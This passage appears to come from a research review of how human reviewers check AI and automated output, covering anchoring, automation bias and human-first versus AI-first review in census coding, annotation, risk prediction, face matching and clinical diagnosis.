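The checkers did worst on the item where the first coders made the most mistakes. Checking cost over 20 percent as much as the original coding but left two-thirds of the industry errors in place. True performance was probably somewhat better. The three skilled coders all agreed on the industry code in only 86 percent of cases, so some of the "errors" were codes that one of them had also chosen.

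Harris, at the NCHS, similarly reported that dependent checking was more effective for items that need no judgement, such as sex, age and place of birth, while independent checking was much more accurate for medical codes. In some studies, dependent checkers had accepted as many as 70 percent of the wrong codes they saw, though they almost never changed a right one.

Checkers who miss errors can also accept batches that should be rejected. Harris considered a plan in which a checker examines 90 codes and accepts the batch if she finds no more than seven errors. If 14 percent of the codes are wrong, the batch has about a 5 percent chance of passing when she catches every error and about a 71 percent chance when she misses half of them.

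Independent checking cost more, took longer and was harder to organise, but the NCHS found ways to reduce the expense. Three coders agreed on about 90 percent of codes, so the third was usually unnecessary. In 1982 the center switched to two independent coders, with an adjudicator for disagreements, and took smaller samples. These changes cut the cost of measuring quality in three medical coding operations by 75 percent. However, the smaller samples were worse at detecting bad lots. A lot with an error rate of about 8 percent could now pass, whereas it would usually have been rejected under the old plan.

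 For a lot with a 10 percent error rate, the chance of passing rose from virtually nil to 30 percent.

### From clerks to AI

These checkers reviewed the work of colleagues, so their catch rates may not hold for AI output. A checker may trust a machine more or less than a colleague, and a machine may make different mistakes. Lyberg also defended the cost of checking partly by arguing that it had a good psychological effect on everyone involved in the coding, but an AI system does not become more careful because someone will check its work.

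The lesson about measurement applies better here. People who can see the answers they are checking tend to report too few errors, and an organisation can check for this by having others judge a small sample blind. Nolla Health could do this for its acne system and review all other cases as usual.

Independent checking still needs a sound way to settle disagreements. In *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012) noted that independent checking is not free of error, and hoped that a better understanding of how checkers think would improve dependent checking.

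### Correcting a program's labels

Researchers who build language software need large collections of text in which people have labelled every word. Since the early 1990s, annotators have often produced these by correcting labels that a program assigned first. The Penn Treebank team, which built an influential collection of labelled English, reported in 1993 that correcting was faster than labelling from scratch and gave better and more consistent labels.

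Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested that conclusion in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, with five trained students and 360 sentences by learners of English. The students labelled each word's part of speech, the word it depends on and the relation between the two. In "you need help", for instance, "help" is a noun and the object of "need", but a program might label it a verb.

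For each sentence, one student wrote labels from scratch and a second reviewed them. A third student reviewed the output of the program Turbo, and a fourth reviewed the output of another program, RBG. Berzak and colleagues used each of the three reviewed versions as an answer key and scored both programs against it. The scores below are the percentage of words for which a program's link and relation both matched the key.

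| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, reviewed | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's labels, reviewed | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's labels, reviewed | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two programs scored equally well against the human key, but each scored higher than the other against the key made from its own output. Each also scored higher against the other's key than against the human one, because the programs shared some mistakes or habits that the reviewers had left in place.

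The keys that began with a program's output were also worse. The fifth student judged the differences without knowing where each version came from, and preferred the human key's link for a word in 64 percent of its differences from the Turbo key and 61 percent of its differences from the RBG key. The reviewers didn't know the source of the labels either, so special trust in machines is unlikely to explain the result. Anchoring or saving effort fits better. But the human key also came from someone reviewing existing labels, so the experiment compares starting from human labels with starting from machine labels and doesn't isolate the effect of seeing an answer first.

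Most of the harm came from labels that only one program had produced. When a reviewer had approved such a label, the judges preferred the human version of the link about 78 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent when both programs had given the same label. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggested that people review the labels that several programs agree on and label the rest from scratch.

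The kind of error matters as well as the number. According to *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), Karën Fort and Benoît Sagot found in 2010 that errors were more systematic when annotators corrected a program's labels and more random when they worked alone. Random errors partly cancel out in totals, since some dentists are coded as doctors and some doctors as dentists. If a program always codes dentists as doctors and reviewers don't correct it, the total for doctors will be too high and the total for dentists too low.

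### Effort, attitudes and pay

Beck and colleagues drew on older studies of dependent checking for an experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A figure "according to the AI" appeared above each table, and the worker had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had written the AI's answers, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same task. They scored the last seven tables, where four of the AI's answers were wrong.

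Half of the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These workers rejected fewer answers and so missed more errors, as would be expected if they were saving effort, but they also rejected fewer correct answers. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher in the simple comparison, at 68 percent against 66 percent, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. Beck and colleagues suggested having different people flag and correct errors if an organisation wants more errors flagged.

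Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate 10 percent of workers made no meaningful difference, and neither did making the AI's first three answers all right or all wrong. The bonus was small and most workers could not win it, so the bonus result is weak evidence about pay in general.

The workers' attitudes to AI and automation mattered more. A week earlier, 1,230 of them had answered questions about these attitudes. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct answers. The researchers did not assign people their attitudes, so something else about the sceptics may explain the result. Scepticism was also an advantage in this test because more than half of the scored answers were wrong. With software that is usually right, scepticism can lower accuracy, as at the invented Hospital B.

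As in the Swedish census, the checkers did much better on easy items. They caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 percent of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of the errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Every worker saw the AI's answers, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they would have done better by reading the tables first.

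### When annotators agree because they saw the same suggestion

Many labelling tasks have no answer key, so researchers use agreement between annotators as a sign of quality. This makes sense if the annotators work independently, because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance, but much less sense if both have seen the same suggestion.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured the effect with 410 online annotators and two sets of conversations. In the main set, New Yorkers talked about COVID-19 and vaccination, and annotators chose from 20 labels for themes such as mistrust or the influence of family. Five people labelled each of 200 quotations. Some annotators saw no suggestions, and others saw labels from the language model GPT-4, either as a list or already highlighted on the screen.

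For 40 percent of the labels GPT-4 proposed, at least three of the five annotators chose the same label without seeing the suggestion. That share rose to between 81 and 87 percent when annotators could see the suggestions. All five agreed with GPT-4's label 8 percent of the time without suggestions and 38 percent of the time when the labels were already highlighted.

The suggestions also raised the model's measured performance. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the majority labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that reflects both wrong and missing labels. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen the model's suggestions.

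The suggestions could also change conclusions about the speakers. Unaided annotators applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 quotations, while those who saw a list of suggestions applied it to 19. We can't tell which number is closer to the truth, because the labels are matters of interpretation and the unaided annotators often disagreed among themselves. The suggestions made annotators feel more confident but did not save time, although those who saw them also had to answer an extra question about their usefulness.

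Agreement between annotators can rise without any improvement in accuracy, as an invented example shows. Suppose that several annotators and an AI answer yes/no questions, that each is right 80 percent of the time, and that all their errors are independent. Now suppose that each annotator sees the AI's answer, accepts it without thinking in a random 70 percent of cases, and decides independently in the rest.

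| | No suggestion | Same AI suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Each annotator is right | 80% | 80% |
| Two annotators agree | 68% | 84% |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 6% | 14% |
| Majority of three is right | 90% | 82% |

Each annotator is exactly as accurate as before, and they agree much more often, but the answers they agree on are more than twice as likely to be wrong. Adding annotators also helps less, because a majority vote among three people corrects many of the mistakes they make independently but few that all three copied from the same source.

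This doubt applies to the Penn Treebank's early results. Annotators agreed on 92.8 percent of part-of-speech labels when they worked from scratch and 96.5 percent when they corrected a program's output, but the higher figure may partly reflect program labels that both annotators left unchanged. Berzak and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate test on 300 newspaper sentences. Two people labelled each sentence from scratch, and two others each reviewed one of the versions. Agreement on links and relations rose from 88.3 to 90.3 percent after review, and a shared suggestion can't explain the rise because the reviewers started from separate versions.

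## Experiments with the general public that vary the order

Since 2019, researchers have run experiments that randomly assign members of the public to judge either before or after seeing the AI's output. The statistical offices had not tested having reviewers judge first. The researchers recruit participants online and pay them a few dollars.

### Predicting arrests and loan defaults

For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In one version, 1,156 people read about criminal defendants and estimated the chance that each would fail to appear in court or be arrested again if released before trial. In the other, 732 people estimated the chance that a borrower would default. Everyone judged 40 real cases and gave their estimates in steps of 10 percentage points. A statistical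 model supplied the AI's estimates.

One group never saw the model's estimate. The AI-first group saw it beside the case description. People in the human-first group recorded their own estimate, then saw the model's and answered again. Three more groups also saw the model's estimate. One got an explanation with it, one answered on a form where it was already filled in, and one was told the real outcome after each answer.

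Each answer scored 1 − (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the estimated chance of the bad outcome and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. If a borrower repays, an estimated 20 percent chance of default scores 0.96, and an estimated 30 percent chance scores 0.91.

| Average score | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without the model | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| AI-first | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Human-first, before seeing the model's estimate | 0.772 | 0.799 |
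| Human-first, final answer | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The human-first group did better than every other group, but not as well as the model alone. Its lead over the AI-first group was only 0.03 standard deviations for defendants and 0.05 for loans, and researchers usually call even 0.2 a small effect.

More surprisingly, the human-first group's first answers were nearly as good as the AI-first group's answers, even though people gave them before seeing the model's estimate for the case. They were also clearly better than the answers of people who never saw the model's estimates. Roughly 70 percent of the human-first group's advantage over these unaided people was already present in its first answers. Green and Chen attribute this to people having learned from the model's estimates for earlier cases.

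Green and Chen did not count errors caught, because a percentage is seldom simply right or wrong. In the human-first group, they found no tendency for people to rely more on the model's better estimates. Human-first review did reduce a racial disparity. People tended to give higher estimates than the model for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. The gap was 2.3 percentage points in the AI-first group and 0.6 in the human-first group.

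*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) tested for anchoring in a similar task. 531 Mechanical Turk workers read about people whom Pennsylvania courts had sentenced. For each person, they estimated the chance of a new arrest within three years and gave a yes-or-no prediction. They first practised on 14 cases without the model, learning the true outcome after each. On the next 25 cases, 260 workers saw the model's percentage from the start, while the other 271 answered first, then saw it and could revise. The model was correct about 66 percent of the time.

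The order made no detectable difference to the yes-or-no predictions. Accuracy was 57.4 percent in the AI-first group and 57.6 percent in the human-first group, and both groups disagreed with the model in 34.6 percent of cases. These figures imply that workers in both groups disagreed with about 38 percent of the model's wrong predictions and 33 percent of its right ones. They could hardly tell its right predictions from its wrong ones, and would have been more accurate if they had always followed it. However, they saw only the model's percentages, not its yes-or-no predictions, so some may not have realised they were disagreeing with it.

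The percentages did differ, but people who saw the model's number later ended up closer to it, which is the opposite of what anchoring predicts. The human-first group's estimates were on average 18.8 points from the model's before they saw it and 13.3 points afterwards, while the AI-first group's were 16.1 points away. One possible reason is that asking someone for a second answer suggests that the first one needs changing. Human-first workers also reported revising their percentages more often, in 59 percent of cases compared with 36 percent for the AI-first group.

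Workers in the human-first group also spent longer on the 40 cases, at 14.9 minutes compared with 11.4 minutes in the AI-first group. The difference is about 8 extra seconds for each case they answered twice, which is a large increase in a task where the median answer took 10 seconds.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. If order had no effect, a difference as large as Green and Chen's would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time for defendants and 2 percent for loans. Fogliato and colleagues had decided in advance to count only results that would arise by chance less than 0.1 percent of the time, so they would have dismissed both differences. In both studies, order had little or no effect on accuracy.

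### Cognitive forcing

A cognitive forcing function is a step in a task that interrupts quick, habitual judgement and makes a person think about the case. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists, a pause before settling on a diagnosis, and a requirement to rule out an alternative. It draws on dual-process theory, which holds that people make most decisions by quick rules of thumb and only occasionally use slower analysis, because it takes effort. A reviewer's rule of thumb might be that the AI is usually right. If the reviewer follows that rule without reading the explanation beside the AI's answer, the explanation doesn't help.

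Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing functions on 199 Mechanical Turk workers. For each photograph of a meal, the workers had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI was right for 75 percent of the meals. For the rest, it failed to identify the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

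Buçinca and colleagues compared three forcing designs with two plain ones. The first forcing design was human-first review. In the second, workers waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. Both plain designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one also displayed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. The table gives results for the workers' first choice, which ingredient to remove.

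| | No AI | Plain designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong but left overall accuracy almost unchanged. The figures imply that workers' accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72 to 67 percent. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this 5-point loss cancelled most of the 19-point gain. Forcing also removed only part of the harm from wrong suggestions, since people with no AI got 49 percent of the same meals right. For the whole decision, including the replacement, workers followed wrong suggestions 30 percent of the time with the plain designs and 26 percent with the forcing designs, a difference that could easily be chance.

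These results are weaker evidence for human-first review than they may seem, because they pool all three forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues did not report the human-first results separately and said only that the three designs did not differ significantly. Each worker tried two of nine designs, including three that the paper leaves out, so only about 45 people used each one. With so few people, even a sizeable difference between waiting and answering first could have gone undetected.

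The direct comparison gives little support to Buçinca and colleagues' further conclusion that people liked the most effective designs least. On a five-point scale, workers' average rating for wanting to use the system often was 3.78 for the plain designs and 3.62 for the forcing designs. Their average trust rating was 3.91 for the plain designs and 3.72 for the forcing designs. Neither difference was statistically significant, although workers rated the forcing designs as more complex.

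The conclusion rests mainly on a correlation. Workers who liked and trusted the system less did better when the AI was wrong, but they may have trusted it less because they noticed its mistakes.

The benefit also varied with how much people enjoy hard thinking, measured by a "need for cognition" questionnaire. Among workers who scored high, the share following wrong suggestions about which ingredient to remove fell from 77 to 57 percent with forcing functions. Among those who scored low, it fell from 50 to 37 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant. Only the high scorers clearly preferred the plain designs, so an organisation that adopts forcing functions may meet the most resistance from the workers who benefit most.

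### Matching faces after a verdict

A person at a border or a bank may have to decide whether two photographs show the same face after an algorithm has already judged them. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces. Some volunteers first saw a verdict on each pair, attributed to a computer or to a person, and others saw none. The verdicts shifted the ratings equally whether volunteers believed they came from a computer or a person.

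The shift was just as large when the verdict seemed to come from a person, so special deference to computers can't explain it. Anchoring can explain it, but so can equal trust in both sources. No group rated the faces before seeing a verdict, so the experiment shows that a verdict influences people but not whether judging first would protect them.

Telling people to disregard an algorithm's verdict does not stop it from influencing them. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an early experiment in which researchers told people to ignore a fictitious algorithm's labels. The algorithm labelled 60 percent of face pairs correctly and 20 percent wrongly, and left the rest unresolved. People were still more accurate when the label was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

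Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that an algorithm's verdict affected people's similarity ratings more when the faces were masked. This may be rational, because masks hide part of the face and leave people with less evidence of their own to weigh against the verdict.

Seeing an AI's answer does not always produce automation bias. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers found none among people who used AI help to classify images obscured by visual noise, so difficulty alone is not enough to make people defer too much.

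### AI summaries and customer reviews

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied the AI summaries that Amazon places above its customer reviews. They asked 278 people in the United States to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale after reading its description. They then read either an AI summary or four customer reviews, rated the product again, read the other source and gave a final rating.

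The researchers rewrote real Amazon summaries so that each had a positive and a negative version covering the same features. They also chose positive and negative sets of real reviews. Each participant saw every combination of summary and reviews, so the two agreed for some products and conflicted for others.

An AI summary moved people's attitudes about 0.9 points in the direction of its verdict when they read it before the customer reviews, and about 0.4 points when they read it afterwards. Most of this difference came from negative summaries, which moved attitudes about 1.5 points when people read them first and 0.6 when they read them second. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. When the two sources conflicted, people sided more with the reviews.

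Wang and colleagues describe the first source as an anchor that only customer reviews could displace. But simple anchoring does not fit the results well, because it should also have reduced the influence of reviews that came second. Instead, people who had already read some reviews may have seen little reason to revise their judgment after reading a summary. Reviews give details and individual experiences that a summary leaves out, so they remain informative after it.

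Participants also underestimated how much the AI summaries influenced them. The summary moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28 percent of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in only 16 percent. Asking reviewers whether the AI influenced them is therefore a poor substitute for recording their answers before and after they see the AI's output. Wang and colleagues could not determine which order led to better decisions, because a product rating has no right answer.

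### Puzzles with a first answer

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people puzzles with right answers, in which they had to work out which panel completed a pattern of shapes. The researchers told them that an AI had been right about 76 percent of the time in the past. The participants answered each puzzle, saw the AI's answer and could revise their own, then saw an explanation and could revise again.

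Participants' accuracy rose from 37.0 percent to 49.8 percent when they saw the AI's answer. The explanation did not improve accuracy further, but it made them more confident. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, each extra point of confidence in that answer, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42 percent lower odds of adopting the AI's.

In a separate study of 100 people, those who received AI help saw the AI's answer from the start. The AI was right on 60 percent of the puzzles. People without help scored 24.6 percent, and the four groups with help scored between 53.5 and 60.5 percent, about as well as the AI alone. On the puzzles the AI got wrong, those four groups found the right answer only 16 to 38 percent of the time.

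The two studies can't be compared fairly, because their participants, selection of puzzles and AI accuracy all differed, and people weren't randomly assigned to one study or the other. The comparison would suggest that people use good advice more fully in AI-first review, but these differences could explain that result.

### Losing the answer "I don't know"

Most of these experiments forced people to choose an answer. In practice, an unsure reviewer can often pass the case to someone else, but this helps only if she recognises that she is unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) used five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether AI advice interferes with this.

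The participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically for some participants. Some also earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for "I don't know".

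| | Said "I don't know" | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 35% | 27% |
| AI answer shown, no money at stake | 1% | 7% |
| No AI, money at stake | 39% | 27% |
| AI answer shown, money at stake | 7% | 14% |

The AI's answers led people to make mistakes where they would otherwise have said "I don't know." Some people must also have given up answers they would have got right alone, because correct answers fell from 27 to 7 percent when no money was at stake. In another of the experiments, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when people could consult the AI.

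Letting people choose whether to see the AI's answer gave little protection. When they had to request it and no money was at stake, they requested it for an average of 5.3 of the six questions and said "I don't know" only 2 percent of the time. This is a reason for caution about the button that Buçinca and colleagues tested as a forcing function, since it doesn't slow down people who press it every time.

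These experiments compared having AI with not having it and did not vary the order, but they still bear on how to design human-first review. If a form requires a first answer, an unsure reviewer has to guess, and a manager who reads the record later can't tell that guess from a firm opinion. Accepting "I don't know" as a first answer records the uncertainty before the AI's answer can remove it. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people who had recorded "I don't know" would keep to it after seeing the AI's answer. They also did not test an AI that is usually right, and people using one would often be sensible to give up "I don't know".

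### Why the results differ

The clearest difference between the tasks is whether a person can see that the AI is wrong. In the meal experiment, the AI's mistakes were visible in the photograph, so anyone who had studied the plate first could notice if it overlooked a pile of rice. The descriptions of offenders gave workers almost no evidence that could expose the AI's errors, so judging first could reveal few of them. Fogliato and colleagues found that even models trained only on the details in the descriptions were right about 65 or 66 percent of the time, the same as the model whose advice the workers saw.

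The AI's accuracy also matters, for the same reason that scepticism hurt the invented Hospital B. Buçinca and colleagues used an AI that was right for three meals in four, and the gains and losses from the forcing functions nearly balanced. If people had changed their behaviour in the same way with an AI that was right 95 percent of the time, overall accuracy would have fallen by about 4 percentage points. With a much less accurate AI, the same forcing functions could look like a clear success.

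Feedback and practice may explain some of the difference between the two arrest studies. Green and Chen's human-first group learned from the model but was never told the actual outcomes. Fogliato and colleagues gave both groups 14 practice cases with true outcomes, which may have taught them much of what they could have learned from the model. But when Green and Chen did tell people the outcome after every case, accuracy fell, apparently because people who had just seen a definite yes or no began to give extreme estimates.

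The effect of judging first can depend on how hard the case is. Cohen and colleagues' results on confidence suggest that people who find a case hard have a weak first answer and give it up easily, so judging first is less likely to keep them from taking good advice but also protects them less from bad advice. On an easy case, a firm first answer protects against the AI's errors, but it can also keep a mistaken person from accepting a correction.

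Incentives differed too, but none of these experiments varied pay and order together. Marcoccia and colleagues found that an incentive of just 10 cents a question doubled the share of right answers among people who saw wrong advice. Most participants in the other studies could also earn more by being accurate, but the amounts were small and nobody's job or reputation was at risk. In 2022, Fogliato and other colleagues studied the same question with radiologists, whose expertise gives them more to lose by deferring and more reason to trust a first impression.

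It is also unclear how much the recorded first answer matters. A 30-second wait gives people time to think without committing them to an answer, and Buçinca and colleagues could not distinguish its effect from that of answering first. Recording an answer also gives people a second attempt at the case, which could improve their decisions even if they never saw the AI's answer. Separating these effects would require a group that answers twice without AI, which neither arrest study nor the published part of the meal study had.

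## Experiments with clinicians that vary the order

Order could affect clinicians differently from online workers, because clinicians know enough to notice some of an AI's errors and are used to defending their professional opinions. Researchers have compared the two orders with radiologists, general physicians and other specialists, but their results conflict on which leads to better final decisions.

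### Veterinary radiologists and dogs' X-rays

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read one X-ray from each of 40 dogs. The radiologists worked for Mars, a pet healthcare company that was considering the AI for its own use. For each X-ray, they marked each of 33 possible findings as present or absent and said whether they would want a colleague's second opinion.

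The AI gave a percentage for each finding and flagged any finding it rated at 60 percent or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the percentages and flags from the start. The other eight completed the whole list first, then clicked a button to reveal the AI's output and could revise their answers.

Between 10 and 13 other radiologists had already labelled each X-ray. The researchers favoured X-rays on which these radiologists had disagreed, to give the AI more chance to influence people. They counted a finding as present if at least half of the radiologists had reported it. By this standard, 7 percent of the findings were present, while the AI flagged 11 percent.

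| | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, all findings | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had not flagged | 7% | 8% |
| Right, all findings (AI alone: 94%) | 91% | 90% |
| Right, clearest findings, when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Right, clearest findings, when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The figures for all findings are not very informative, because most findings were absent. A radiologist who reported nothing on any X-ray would have agreed with the AI 89 percent of the time and been right 93 percent of the time. The roughly 145 findings that the AI flagged are more informative, and the average AI-first reader accepted about nine more of them than the average human-first reader. But only 52 percent of the flags were right, so accepting more of them added nearly as many errors as true findings.

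The last two rows cover the findings on which the company's lead radiologist expected the least disagreement. AI-first readers caught 62 percent of the AI's errors on these findings and overturned 4 percent of its right answers. Human-first readers caught 66 percent and overturned 6 percent. If the AI was right on 94 percent of these findings, as it was overall, final accuracy would be about 94 percent in the AI-first group and 92 percent in the human-first group. The human-first readers would then catch slightly more errors but be slightly less accurate overall, like the invented Hospital B. The 4-point difference in errors caught could easily be due to chance, however.

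The order had little effect on how often readers accepted the AI's flags on critical findings, which need immediate care. AI-first readers accepted 67 percent of these flags and human-first readers accepted 65 percent. For non-critical findings, AI-first readers accepted 76 percent and human-first readers 65 percent. Fogliato and colleagues suggested that readers put more effort into critical findings and so paid less attention to the flags. They devised this comparison after seeing the main results, so it is tentative and needs further research.

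With eight people in one group, a single unusual radiologist can shift the average noticeably. The researchers had selected 24 radiologists, but only 19 completed the task. They counted a result as significant if it would arise by chance less than 10 percent of the time, rather than the 5 percent most researchers use. For agreement with the AI, they tested only for a difference in the direction they expected. By that test, the gap in overall agreement would arise by chance 4 percent of the time and the gap in accepted flags 7 percent. Testing for a difference in either direction would roughly double both figures.

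### The jump at the flagging threshold

A radiologist may report a flagged finding because she can see it on the X-ray herself, so accepting a flag doesn't prove that the flag influenced her. To address this, Fogliato and colleagues compared findings just above and just below the 60 percent cut-off. A finding that the AI rates at 59 percent should be about as visible as one it rates at 61 percent, but only the second gets a red triangle. If readers report the second much more often, the triangle is the likely cause.

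The researchers fitted a line to the reporting rate on each side of the 60 percent cut-off and measured the gap between the lines at that point. The gap was 24 percentage points for AI-first readers and 11 for human-first readers. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time, which makes it the strongest evidence of anchoring in the experiment. The raw reporting rate also rose more for AI-first readers, from 20 percent of findings just below the cut-off to 48 percent of those just above it, compared with a rise from 25 to 40 percent for human-first readers.

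The human-first group's gap is surprising, because these readers answered before any triangle appeared and afterwards added only 47 flagged findings, about 4 percent of the flagged findings they read. Something else probably produced much of their gap. The lines may have fitted the data badly, or the findings just above the cut-off may have been easier to see. Both groups read the same X-rays, so the same problem presumably inflated the AI-first gap too. The difference between the groups, 0.13, is therefore a better estimate of the early flag's effect than 0.24.

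### Independent or merely committed

The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's flag changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. When their first answer conflicted with the flag, they revised it about 5 percent of the time, far less often than people switched in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues examined.

In the human-first arrangement, more than 99 percent of the final answers were ones the radiologists had given without the AI. The experiment therefore came close to comparing AI-first review with no AI.

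The radiologists would probably have been more accurate if they had deferred to the AI more often. The overall accuracy and agreement figures imply that the AI was right in about two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. But "right" here means matching the majority of other radiologists, who often disagreed among themselves, so the radiologists who resisted the AI may sometimes have been exercising sound judgement.

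But weighing a disagreement carefully should sometimes make a reader less sure, and the human-first readers showed little sign of this. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a second opinion 6 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for AI-first readers. For critical findings, the figures were 9 and 22 percent. The human-first readers also often spent very little time on the AI's output.

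Commitment to a first answer and a wish to save effort explain this behaviour equally well. Rechecking 33 finished items is tedious, keeping an answer required no action, and no dog's treatment depended on the result. To separate these explanations, researchers would need another group that studied each X-ray without the AI but recorded nothing before seeing its output. For future work, Fogliato and colleagues proposed showing readers only their disagreements with the AI, which would also reduce the effort of a second look.

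The lack of serious revision may also explain why the human-first order took no longer. The median time per X-ray was 139 seconds in the human-first group and 152 seconds in the AI-first group, and the averages were 191 and 189 seconds. Individual speeds varied so much that the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference. A clinic that persuaded its radiologists to reconsider each disagreement should expect reviews to take longer.

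Human-first readers also rated the AI lower. They called it useful for 17 percent of X-rays, compared with 36 percent in the AI-first group. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 2.5 on average for making them faster, compared with 4.2. Some of this difference is expected, because the AI can't save readers work they have already done.

### Physicians and written cases

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested a more conversational AI with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing which group it came from.

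The AI was a version of GPT-4 with instructions for working alongside a physician. In the AI-first group, physicians pasted in the case and could read the AI's diagnoses and next steps before writing their own. Physicians in the human-first group wrote their answers using conventional resources such as Google and PubMed. They then gave the AI the case and their answers, read its reply, and kept or revised what they had written. In both groups, the AI could also produce a table comparing its diagnoses with the physician's.

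The AI-first group scored 85 percent on average, the human-first group 82 percent, and physicians using only conventional resources 75 percent. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a lead of 1.7 points for the human-first group to a lead of 7.6 points for the AI-first group, so the trial does not rule out a difference large enough to matter to a hospital. Everett and colleagues planned the trial to detect a gap of 10 points, but they overestimated its ability to do so because they counted cases instead of physicians. Several cases from one physician provide less information than the same number from different physicians.

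The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, with a confidence interval from about 1 to 16 percentage points. This part of the score is worth four points, so the lead is about a third of a point per case. The result is less reliable than the main comparison because it was one of several secondary comparisons, and because the researchers used a simpler test that apparently did not account for each physician contributing several cases.

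The human-first physicians were much more willing to revise their answers than the veterinary radiologists. After they read the AI's reply, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so recording an answer first doesn't always make clinicians hold on to it. The two groups may have differed because a written reply that gives reasons is more persuasive than a percentage beside a box, and because reconsidering one diagnosis is less work than rechecking 33 findings.

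Everett and colleagues had no separate group working without AI. The 75 percent is the human-first group's own score before its members saw the AI's reply, so the group's improvement of about 7 points is a before-and-after comparison. Some of that improvement could come from a second attempt at the case. The AI-first physicians never answered without the AI, so nobody can check whether they were better diagnosticians to begin with.

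The groups were small and uneven, with 27 physicians in the AI-first group and 43 in the human-first group. The researchers randomised whole sessions of up to five people, not individuals. The groups were similar in seniority, but their mix of hospitals differed. For example, Stanford supplied 21 percent of the human-first group and 7 percent of the AI-first group.

The paper reports the score of the AI working alone as 90 percent in the abstract, 87 percent in the results section and a median of 89.5 percent in the discussion. The abstract of the earlier preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, also gives 90 percent. The 90 is probably the median, rounded. The physicians' scores of 85, 82 and 75 are averages, so 87 is the better figure to compare them with. By that measure, the AI-first group scored 2 points below the AI alone, and the human-first group 5 points below. The comparison is rough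 because the AI's score rests on only 30 responses. The AI also listed seven next steps without ranking them, and the graders marked only the first three.

Human-first review averaged 688 seconds per case and AI-first review averaged 631, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six human-first physicians who had not followed the instructions, the gap widened to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. They made that comparison after the fact, but an extra minute or so is plausible when people reconsider their answers.

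### When the AI receives the physician's answer first

Everett and colleagues also found a possible influence in the opposite direction, from physician to AI. A language model's reply depends on all the text it has received, and in the human-first group that text included the physician's diagnoses. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's input, but while reading the transcripts they began to suspect that it was not doing so.

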